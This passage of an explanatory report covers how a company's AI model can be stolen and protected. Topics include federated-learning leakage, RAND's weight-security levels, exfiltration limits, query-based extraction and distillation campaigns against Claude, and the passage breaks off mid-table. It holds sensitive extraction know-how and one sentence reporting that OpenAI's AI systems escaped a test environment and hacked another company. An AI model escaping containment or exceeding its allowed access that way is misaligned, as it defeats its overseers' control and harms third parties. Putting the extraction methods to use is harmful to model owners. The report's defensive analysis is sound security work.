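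p(1 − p) · Σ‖r_k‖² + ‖(x_0 − a_0) + p · Σ r_k‖²

where *p* is the chance that the server selects this client in a given round, r_k is the error in the eavesdropper's guess about the other clients' changes at round *k*, x_0 is the client's starting model, and a_0 is the eavesdropper's guess at it. Better guesses about the starting model and the other clients generally lower the protection, and perfect ones reduce it to zero. The server can raise protection by adjusting how often it selects the client.

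In the experiments, eight clients trained a small image classifier for 30 rounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. The eavesdropper caught half of the uploads, which contained only differences. The client's own model reached an accuracy of 55% to 63%. The eavesdropper's model reached 10% to 12%, about what random guessing gives, and catching every upload raised this only to about 13%. With half of the uploads and a copy of the client's first model to start from, it reached 20% to 30%. This eavesdropper did not try to guess what the other clients were doing, and a more capable one might do better.

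Maity and Chakrabarti also compare differential privacy with sending differences. On training images that the eavesdropper reconstructed from the intercepted traffic, the eavesdropper's model classified less than 1% correctly when clients sent differences, and 13% to 38% when they used differential privacy. This comparison is limited because the clients with differential privacy uploaded their full weights, and the experiment assumed that the eavesdropper intercepted two of those uploads near the end of training. The images also differed between the two cases. The noise was very weak, at ε = 100, because stricter settings badly damaged the client's accuracy. The figures do support the claim that noise will not protect a model that a client transmits in full. A company could also add noise to differences.

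Ordinary encryption of the connection would stop this eavesdropper but not a participating hospital, which doesn't need to guess the other clients' changes because the server sends it the result in every round.

### Participants who only want the model

Some clients join a federation to get the model and contribute nothing. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) calls them free riders and describes how they fake their updates. The crudest send back the model they just received, and others add a little random noise to it first. Cleverer ones subtract the previous global model from the current one and submit the difference as if it came from training. In all three cases, they build the fake update from models the server sent them.

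Besides a lack of data, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) gives privacy concerns and insufficient computing power as reasons why free riders skip the training. Nakamura considers organisations that begin honestly and stop later, perhaps because their budgets or their relations with competitors have changed. Contracts between institutions may require each one to train, but they do not give the server a technical way to check that it did.

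In Nakamura's detection method, each client sends the server a record of which weights in one layer changed most during its training. The server computes what that record would look like if the client had faked it from earlier global models, then flags clients whose records match the fake too closely or differ too much from everyone else's. In tests with ten clients, one of which stopped training after the second round, the method averaged an F1 score of at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed free riders and false alarms lower it.) When there were no free riders, the method wrongly flagged honest clients about 9% of the time on one dataset and 10% on another.

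The server then leaves the flagged clients' updates out of the average, but still sends those clients the next global model. Nakamura acknowledges that this may be unfair. The server could instead give each client a model whose quality reflects its contribution, which Avent and colleagues mention as an incentive in federations of competing businesses. Idle clients would then not receive the best model, but the hospital with the most scans would, and contributing more does not make a participant less able to steal the model.

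*FedThief* (2025) describes an attack in which malicious clients upload false parameters to damage the shared model and separately compute a good version for themselves. The paper notes that members of business alliances are often competitors as well as collaborators.

### When the participants own the model

If the hospitals own the model jointly, a hospital that keeps its copy has not stolen it. Avent and colleagues observe that in many practical projects between organisations, only the participants in training receive the final model. The outsider may then be whoever runs the server. Liao and colleagues designed their system for clients who want to keep a commercial model from an untrusted server. The server adds up masked models and gets only an intermediate result. The clients carry out the last step themselves, so every client, but not the server, ends up with the global model.

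So whether sending out the weights is a leak depends on the agreement, not on the technique. Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *Federated Learning with Privacy-preserving and Model IP-right-protection*, list a model's ownership and its parameters as separate things to protect. They want to protect the parameters because an attacker could use them to reconstruct training data, and ownership because a federated model is a valuable asset that people may plagiarise or redistribute.

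Joint ownership also leaves some of the risk in place. A co-owner can sell the model to an outsider or keep using it after leaving the group, even if the agreement forbids it. An intruder can get the weights by breaking into any one of at least twenty buildings. The company in the example plans to sell diagnoses and regards the hospitals as suppliers of training, so each of the 2,000 downloads gives someone else a copy of its product.

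### Sending clients a worse model

In *SentinelFL*, Kwon and Choi propose a way to send clients a version of the model that is good enough to train but too poor to be worth stealing. They have in mind a platform that trains models on commission, where the clients are hired to help train the model and the finished model belongs to a customer.

In each round, the server divides the selected clients into two groups. It adds random noise to the weights it sends to one group and subtracts the same noise from the weights it sends to the other. It chooses enough noise to bring the accuracy of both versions below a threshold. The clients train as usual, and when the server averages their results, the noise largely cancels. To steady the process, the server also includes the previous round's clean global model, which clients never receive, in the average, counting it as several extra clients.

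Kwon and Choi tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with five clients in each group and a threshold of 60% accuracy. The customer's model was about as accurate as one from ordinary federated averaging, while the versions sent to clients stayed below the threshold. Clients did no extra work, which is an advantage over encryption. However, MNIST is a very easy task, and Kwon and Choi did not test whether a client could repair its copy.

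Such an attempt looks promising for several reasons. Both groups' versions start from identical weights, *w*, before the server adds or subtracts the noise, ξ. Two clients from opposite groups can therefore compare copies and compute

((w + ξ) + (w − ξ)) / 2 = w

which removes the noise exactly. They still would not have the customer's model, because *w* leaves out the server's steadying copies, but they would have the clients' average without its disguise.

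A client working alone also has ways around the noise. The server adds noise only from the fourth round onwards, so every client selected before then receives a clean early model. The noise also affects only the first layer, which has 288 weights in this test, not counting a few constants. The second layer has more than 18,000, and the server sends them all unaltered. A client with some data of its own could freeze the unaltered layers and retrain the small noisy one. An honest client already makes ten training passes over its data in every round, starting from the degraded model. The 60% limit applies only to the model the client receives, before this training.

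A client can produce a useful update only if the weights it receives still contain most of what the model learned in earlier rounds, which is also what a thief wants. Other designs avoid this conflict by letting a client train on weights it cannot read. Avent and colleagues suggest doing the client's share of the work inside a trusted execution environment or on encrypted weights. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini split the weights between pairs of clients so that neither has a usable copy.

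## Theft of the weights themselves

Hiding the weights from the clients during training would remove one way to steal them. The company would still have copies, and so would anyone who stores or runs the model for it.

### Where the weights are readable

A company can encrypt its model file so that a thief who copies the disk gets only scrambled data. But ordinary hardware cannot run a network on encrypted weights, so the server has to decrypt them first. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for AI laboratories, points out that the weights have to be decrypted even inside accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic. Whenever the company trains the model or answers a clinic's query, the accelerators' memory holds a readable copy of the weights.

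The diagnostic company probably has many other copies. Its training program saves the weights at intervals in case of a crash, its engineers copy them to test machines, and its backup system copies all of those files. If a hospital chain insists on running the model on its own servers, the company has to send it the weights. If the company sells a phone app that works offline, everyone who downloads the app receives them too. A thief needs only one copy and can choose the least protected one.

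### How the weights get out

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the usual starting point on this subject. The report lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Two of the 38, model extraction and distillation, use a model's answers. Most of the others help a thief reach the file that holds the weights or the hardware that runs the model.

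An intruder might exploit a flaw in software the company has not updated, or trick an employee into giving up a password, and then gain further permissions until they can reach the weights. An insider already has some of those permissions. Insiders may take a bribe, give in to a threat, or have applied for the job on a rival's behalf. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

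A supply-chain attack reaches the company through something it buys or downloads, such as a server component or open-source code. A side-channel attack works out facts about the network from physical measurements of the hardware running it, such as power consumption or radio emissions. *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (2024), a review of such attacks, found practical limitations in the common ones and confirmed those limitations on a commercial AI chip.

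Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. Guards at the data centre cannot stop an engineer from copying a file over the network, and strict passwords do not help if someone steals a disk of unencrypted backups.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

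| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, restricted access, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware keys for logging in |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies; interfaces that make copying difficult; approval by two people |
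| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of defence |

SL1 to SL4 are each meant to be likely to stop the attackers they target. For SL5, RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim this, and in 2024 it considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology.

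The levels organise expert judgement rather than results from tests of real laboratories. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND was also considering the largest language models, whose files take up terabytes, so parts of its advice do not fit a small model that reads scans.

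### What the main measures stop

Keeping fewer copies of the weights protects against an intruder who finds a forgotten backup. At SL3, each new copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and at most 20 people can make one. Having fewer copies doesn't stop someone who reaches one of those that remain, but it gives the security team fewer places to watch.

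Requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code stops an insider who acts alone or an intruder who has taken over one employee's account, but not two insiders who cooperate. SL4 adds a waiting period of, for example, 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that an attacker with several stolen accounts cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

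Hardened interfaces let people use the model without being able to read its weights. An engineer testing the diagnostic model sends it a scan and gets back a diagnosis, but the software has no command that returns the weights. Designers also have to consider repeated use, because a function that reveals one weight at a time will eventually reveal them all. The restriction inconveniences researchers because, as RAND notes, many existing tools for debugging a model or studying how it works need full access to the weights.

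RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. Good interfaces ease this conflict by reducing the number of people who need the weights to do their jobs.

### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who has got past all of these measures still has to move the file. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 9 days at 10 megabits per second. The slower transfer gives a security team a reasonable chance of noticing.

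RAND suggests much stricter limits. At SL4, hardware such as a deliberately slow cable limits all data leaving the protected system to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 13 kilobits per second, slower than a 1990s dial-up modem. At SL3, RAND's example limit for some researchers' access is 400 KB per hour.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 TB | Time to send 100 GB |
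|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 50 GB per year (RAND's SL4 example) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 KB per hour (RAND's SL3 example) | 285 years | 29 years |

A physical limit works even if nobody detects the attack. Thiergart and colleagues therefore rely on it as the measure that still works when the others have failed.

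The last column matters because a thief does not need the whole file. A model often works well with four bits per weight, which halves the 1 TB file, and part of a model may be useful by itself. A company that calculates its limit from the full file size will therefore overestimate its protection, and RAND advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that weights can be compressed far more than people had thought if the thief accepts slow decompression, and that this greatly shortens the theft.

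A limit on outgoing data also restricts the model's answers. If a token of text takes about four bytes, 50 GB a year allows about 400 tokens per second for all users together. That might be enough for a research team, but it is far too little for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are practical. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a language model's output for signs that someone is using it to smuggle out the weights, with the aim of making a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

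A more basic problem for the diagnostic company is that its model may be small. An image classifier might take up only 100 MB, which a gigabit connection sends in less than a second and a 10-megabit connection in 80 seconds. A limit of 5% a year would be 5 MB. If each diagnosis takes 100 bytes, the company could send out only 50,000 diagnoses a year, and a thief who used the whole limit every year would still need 20 years to take the model. Thiergart and colleagues state that this kind of limit assumes the model is much larger than the output legitimate users need. If it isn't, the company has to rely more on keeping few copies of the model and controlling who can reach them.

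### What laboratories have promised since

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI risks by experts from many countries, some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, the attackers covered by RAND's SL3. Other developers have made no public commitment about security.

Several laboratories raise their security as their models become more capable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one such policy, apparently Google DeepMind's. The policy recommends security level 2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could significantly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate that research. It says the whole field must adopt level 4, because security that strict may slow a developer down. The levels are only recommendations,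 and a developer that waits for its competitors may never reach level 4.

Thiergart and colleagues belong to a non-profit task force, founded in March 2025, that aims to let laboratories reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. They plan for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their March 2026 draft puts every system that needs direct access to the weights inside a "weight enclave", a network within a single building that runs only approved code and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. The draft leaves each laboratory to set this limit according to the size of its model and the threats it expects.

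Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which states that being named as a contributor does not imply endorsement. The draft adapts an existing NIST catalogue of security controls and focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features. It leaves open whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still describes protecting weights from the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

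In a follow-up report, RAND applies its framework to algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build and train a model. These insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely.

### Models inside apps

A company that puts its model in a phone app cannot use most of these measures, because the thief owns the phone it runs on. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on stealing and protecting such models and tested some of it on real apps. They collected about 210,000 Android apps and found about 16,500 models in them, of which about 3,000 were distinct.

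Nayan and colleagues unpacked the apps with an existing tool and obtained 48.81% of all the models, and 33.83% of the distinct ones, in readable form. The owners had not encrypted these files. A study five years earlier had drawn attention to the problem, but the share of readable models rose over the four years that Nayan and colleagues examined.

Nayan and colleagues suspect that many developers leave their models unencrypted because the available tools do not suit them. Many of the tools work only with one manufacturer's products, and the few research tools mostly support TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework that accounted for only about 7% of the models in the collection. The time encryption takes does not explain the problem, since an ordinary phone encrypted a 1 MB model in 0.05 seconds and decrypted it in 0.02. Encryption would prevent theft on this scale, but the app still has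 to decrypt the model to run it, so encryption offers less protection against someone who studies a single app closely.

Other attacks worked much less well outside the laboratory. Nayan and colleagues tried to recover ten encrypted models from the phone's memory but obtained none that was complete and useful. Some apps required a local bank account or phone number before running the model. The review's team could reproduce only 8 of the 25 published attacks it lists, partly because most of the researchers had not released their code. Of the side-channel and similar attacks, the team reproduced 2 out of 14. These usually require the attacker's program to run on the same device as the model or to share its memory, which makes them hard to carry out on a large scale.

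An app developer therefore has more reason to worry about the simplest attack than about the most sophisticated ones. The same gap affects the defences. ShadowNet, which runs part of a model in protected hardware, worked on the models from its own paper, but it needed so much manual preparation that the team could not test it on the models they had collected.

### Which thefts are public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights. RAND's report, however, says that a leading model had already leaked beyond recall at least once, and perhaps twice. It was referring to a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model that leaked in January 2024. Meta had been giving its model to approved researchers, and Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked its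 model. Neither leak required a break-in, which may be why the later report does not count them. They are more relevant to the diagnostic company than a break-in would be, because its hospitals also receive the weights legitimately.

AI companies have had other breaches, but a breach is not in itself a theft of weights. The same report mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI said its own AI systems had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) describes campaigns that tried to copy Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through their answers.

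The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### If the company used federated learning or differential privacy

A model trained with DP-SGD has the same number of weights as one trained without noise, and the company stores and runs it in the same way, so its security team has the same work to do. A 1 TB file still takes 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second. An insider needs the same permissions to copy it, and someone who unpacks an app containing the model finds the same kind of file.

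Federated learning adds to that work. Each of the twenty hospitals has its own servers, backups, staff and suppliers, and a thief can use any of the routes above against any hospital. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a theft from at least one of the 21 organisations is then 1 − 0.99²¹, or about 19%.

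The strictest measures are also incompatible with ordinary federated averaging. RAND's SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights. An output limit of 5% a year would let one full copy leave the company every 20 years, whereas the hospital project sends out 2,000 copies. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may make training a model across several sites infeasible, even when one laboratory owns them all.

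## Copying a model through its answers

A clinic that buys diagnoses sends scans to the company and receives results, but never the model's weights. A rival that signs up as a clinic gets the same access. Even if the company keeps every copy of the weights secure, the results still carry information about the model, and a few of them are enough to reconstruct a very simple model completely.

### Solving for the weights

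Suppose a model takes two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and returns the score

2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

A thief knows that the model has two weights and an offset, but not their values. At (0, 0) both weights are multiplied by zero, so the answer is the offset. The answer at (1, 0) is the offset plus the first weight, and the answer at (0, 1) is the offset plus the second. The thief can therefore work out all three values from three queries.

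Now suppose that the company trained the model with differential privacy, and the noise moved the weights to 1.7 and −1.2 and the offset to 0.6. The same three queries recover those numbers too:

| Query | Answer after ordinary training | Answer after training with noise | What the thief works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 | Offset: 0.5, or 0.6 with noise |
| (1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.3 | First weight: 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, or 2.3 − 0.6 = 1.7 |
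| (0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.6 | Second weight: −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, or −0.6 − 0.6 = −1.2 |

DP-SGD adds noise only during training, so every answer comes from the same three numbers and the equations remain consistent.

The company could make its answers less precise. If it rounds the noisy model's scores to whole numbers, the answer at (0, 0) becomes 1. But the thief can then ask about (1000, 0), where the unrounded score of 1,700.6 becomes 1,701. The difference between the two answers, divided by 1,000, again gives 1.7 for the first weight. The company could block that particular query by rejecting implausible measurements.

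Suppose instead that the company returns only "yes" for a positive score and "no" for a negative one. With the original weights and x₂ = 0, the answer flips at x₁ = −0.25. The thief can find that point by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, and 20 queries narrow a range of length 1 to about a millionth. A similar search with x₁ = 0 finds a flip at x₂ = 0.5. These two points determine the weights and offset up to a common multiple. For example, a model with weights 4 and −2 and offset 1 fits both points and gives the same yes or no as the original to every query, so it works equally well as a copy.

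### Two attacks on commercial services

Vassilev and colleagues credit Tramèr and colleagues with the first attacks of this kind. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes how Tramèr and colleagues copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, which let customers train a model and sell access to it. One Amazon model, which recognised handwritten digits, was a logistic regression. This type of model computes a weighted sum like the one above and converts it into a probability. Anyone can reverse that conversion, so the attacker again only has to solve equations. Copying the model took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a BigML decision tree, which assessed credit risk through a series of yes-or-no questions, took 1,150 queries. The researchers also found that withholding the probabilities did not reliably prevent extraction.

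Those models were tiny by today's standards. Eight years later, Carlini and colleagues applied algebra to commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have tens of thousands of entries. If there are 1,024 internal numbers, every set of scores is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 patterns. An attacker who collects more than 1,024 sets of scores can count the independent patterns to find the layer's width, then recover its weights up to a change of coordinates.

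Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada (width 1,024) and Babbage (width 2,048), for under $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack did not recover the other layers, so its results were not enough to run a copy of either model. It also needed detailed information about token scores, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack.

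### What answers cannot reveal

A deeper network mixes its weights in ways that answers cannot always separate. Take a network with one internal unit that computes max(0, 2x), and an output layer that multiplies the result by 3. A second network computes max(0, x) and multiplies by 6. For every x,

3 · max(0, 2x) = 6 · max(0, x)

If a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, a thief cannot work out from any number of queries whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, because both pairs give the same answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Jagielski and colleagues for the general result that exact extraction of machine-learning models is impossible. Simple linear models are an exception because each weight has its own visible effect on the answer.

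A thief doesn't need the exact weights, because both networks above would sell equally well. The next best aim is a functionally equivalent copy, which has different weights but gives the same answer to every input. Vassilev and colleagues report that extracting even this kind of copy is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Particular networks can be much easier, and the 2020 paper reports recovering functionally equivalent copies of small networks with one hidden layer.

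Neither limit gives the diagnostic company much protection, because neither rules out a copy that gives nearly the same answers on nearly all real scans. Such a copy would satisfy a rival.

### Training a surrogate

To get such a copy, the rival can gather chest scans that no doctor has labelled and train a surrogate on the service's diagnoses of them. The rival then tests the surrogate, chooses more scans likely to be informative, and repeats the process.

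If the rival has 50,000 scans and the service charges $2 for each, the labels cost $100,000. The rival does not have to recruit twenty hospitals or pay doctors to make the diagnoses. It still needs scans, computing power and some engineering skill, but the surrogate's architecture need not match the company's. Running the service on encrypted scans would not prevent this, because customers, including the rival, have to be able to read the diagnoses.

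A rival can save money by querying the scans that the surrogate classifies with low confidence, since confirming a confident prediction improves the surrogate little. This strategy is called active learning. Vassilev and colleagues also describe using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which queries to send. Answers with probabilities help as well, since "73% likely to be pneumonia" provides more information for training the surrogate than "pneumonia".

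A surrogate can be accurate without being a close copy. Accuracy is the share of test scans that it diagnoses correctly. Agreement, which researchers also call fidelity, is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target. Suppose that the company's model gives yes-or-no diagnoses and is right on 90 scans out of 100:

| Surrogate | Accuracy | Agreement with the company's model |
|---|---|---|
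| Makes exactly the same ten mistakes | 90% | 100% |
| Makes ten mistakes on other scans | 90% | 80% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% |

A rival that sells diagnoses would want the surrogate that makes no mistakes, while an attacker studying the company's model to prepare another attack would want the one that repeats its mistakes. A surrogate's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how closely it reproduces the target, and high agreement on ordinary scans does not guarantee agreement on unusual ones.

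### Distilling language models

Developers of language models can use the same method on a much larger scale, usually without trying to match every answer. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. For example, a company that wants a better programming assistant can ask another company's model thousands of programming questions and none about poetry.

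Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek in the three campaigns it described in February 2026. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which produces a reward signal for training another model, and write out the reasoning behind answers it had already completed, because a model learns more from worked reasoning than from a bare result. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new one within 24 hours.

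A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September and covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ThePrint, Anthropic accused seven laboratories based in China and linked the largest campaign to Alibaba. *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives Anthropic's figures as more than 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July, and more than 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

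Part of that traffic may have been resale of Claude's answers rather than distillation. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes Anthropic's claim that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from its own customers over ten days, mostly to Claude, and showed them the replies. A company that only resells answers has no copy of the model if the supplier cuts it off. Anthropic says that Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges for training, which would be distillation.

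### The agencies' advisory

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on September 8, two days before Anthropic's report. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests. They say Moonshot trained Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation.

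The agencies say the companies copying the models sent some requests through the American companies' own interfaces, and others through cloud providers or resellers that hide who the customer is. They also used a grey market of proxy services to get around regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, automated systems switched to another.

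The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1 came out, so only later updates of DeepSeek's models could have learned from it. The agencies also say that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference without direct evidence, and a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

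American AI companies have also made accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). These accounts partly support one another, but all come from one side.

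### The replies

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Moonshot also declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek did not reply, as 林 reports. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded by urging the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

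Moonshot had answered similar accusations in July. In *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, 李 (2026) quotes Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, denying that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and attributing its performance to new architecture. 李 also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI criticised K3's release but accepted that distillation alone could not explain its performance. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the claims.

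According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 about two weeks later, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a leading model in 15 days. This is a good reply to the claim that Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable, but a weaker one to the agencies' claim, because a developer can train a model for months on other data and add another model's answers near the end.

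### Is distillation theft of the model?

There is a strong case that copying a model through its answers is not theft. The original weights never leave their owner's servers, and the new model has its own weights, which its developer trained. The provider sold the answers, or at least delivered them through its normal service. Anthropic describes distillation as a legitimate method, and its objection is to the breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. CNAS notes that OpenAI offers customers tools for distillation, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows other developers to train models on R1's output.

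Before the advisory appeared, China's Ministry of Commerce argued in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It called them a double standard, saying that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points to another inconsistency, since artists, authors and publishers are suing the American companies for training on their work without permission.

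The agencies answer that opening thousands of accounts under false details and extracting reasoning that the provider tries to hide are different from buying an advertised service. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, takes a position between these two. 林 reports that he defends distillation as a way of learning, but believes those who break contracts or violate privacy should be held responsible.

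The phrase "theft of the model" is therefore misleading if it suggests that someone took the weights. Distillation reproduces some of a model's behaviour, and whether that is wrongful depends on how the developer got access and what it had agreed to. Whether the copying is called theft makes little commercial difference to the diagnostic company.

### Limits, detection and altered answers

A limit on queries cannot protect a model that can be worked out from three answers, but it can slow down a rival that needs 50,000. If each account is limited to 1,000 queries an hour, the rival would need 50 hours with one account but only one hour with 50. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged only about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, so a limit on each account would have to be very strict to have much effect, and a busy clinic would soon reach such a limit.

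Companies try to detect copying by looking for patterns across accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for individual subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a large business. Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. It also found tens of thousands of nearly identical prompts, each of which would have looked harmless by itself.

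This worked well enough for Anthropic to identify MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But a provider can recognise a pattern only after answering many of the queries that form it, and it cannot take those answers back. Distillers also adapt; one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. No provider can see all of a campaign spread over several services, so the agencies want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to share what they find. SecureWorld observes that competing laboratories have no established way to do this, and that the agencies do not say who would organise it.

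The agencies' most contentious recommendation is to alter the answers given to suspected distillers. A provider might shorten the reasoning, vary the style, or give different but correct reasoning to make the answers less useful for training. The agencies advise against telling suspects, because they would then switch accounts, but want providers to inform legitimate safety researchers. The Next Web objects that any ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

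False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 customers are distillers, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 9 distillers and about 100 honest customers. If a diagnostic service deliberately gave worse answers, it could also harm patients. The company could safely withhold the probability and give only the diagnosis, but a surrogate model can still learn from diagnoses alone.

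The campaigns against Claude support the warning from Vassilev and colleagues that determined attackers can get around query limits and detection. These measures still make copying slower and more expensive, which may be enough to protect a model that few people would pay much to copy. Unlike the provider of a public chatbot, the diagnostic company sells only to clinics, so it can check that each customer is a registered medical practice and compare the number of scans with the number of patients. A rival would then have to find real clinics willing to pass on their results.

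## Whether differentially private noise makes copying harder

The noise added when training a model with differential privacy may also make the model harder to copy through its answers. The definition of differential privacy does not guarantee this effect, but researchers have tested for it.

Whether noise makes copying harder depends on where the company adds it. DP-SGD adds it during training. The weights are fixed after that, so the same scan always gets the same answer. The company can also add noise to the model's answers, so that a clinic sometimes receives a different answer from the one the model computed.

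### Copying models trained with DP-SGD

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested DP-SGD against several attacks in *ML-DOCTOR*. They used four public image collections: CelebA (faces labelled by expression and make-up), FMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes), UTKFace (faces labelled by race) and STL10 (animals and vehicles). On each collection, they trained one small classifier in the ordinary way and two with DP-SGD, at values of ε between about 5 and 10. The attacker sent the model similar pictures that were not in the training set, then trained a surrogate with the same architecture on the probabilities it returned.

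DP-SGD did what its designers intended. On CelebA, an attacker who had the weights and guessed whether a picture was in the training set was right 72.1% of the time against the ordinary model. Against the private model the figure was 50.0%, the same as tossing a coin. The effect on copying was much less consistent:

| Collection | ε | Target's accuracy without and with DP-SGD | Surrogate's agreement without and with DP-SGD |
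|---|---|---|---|
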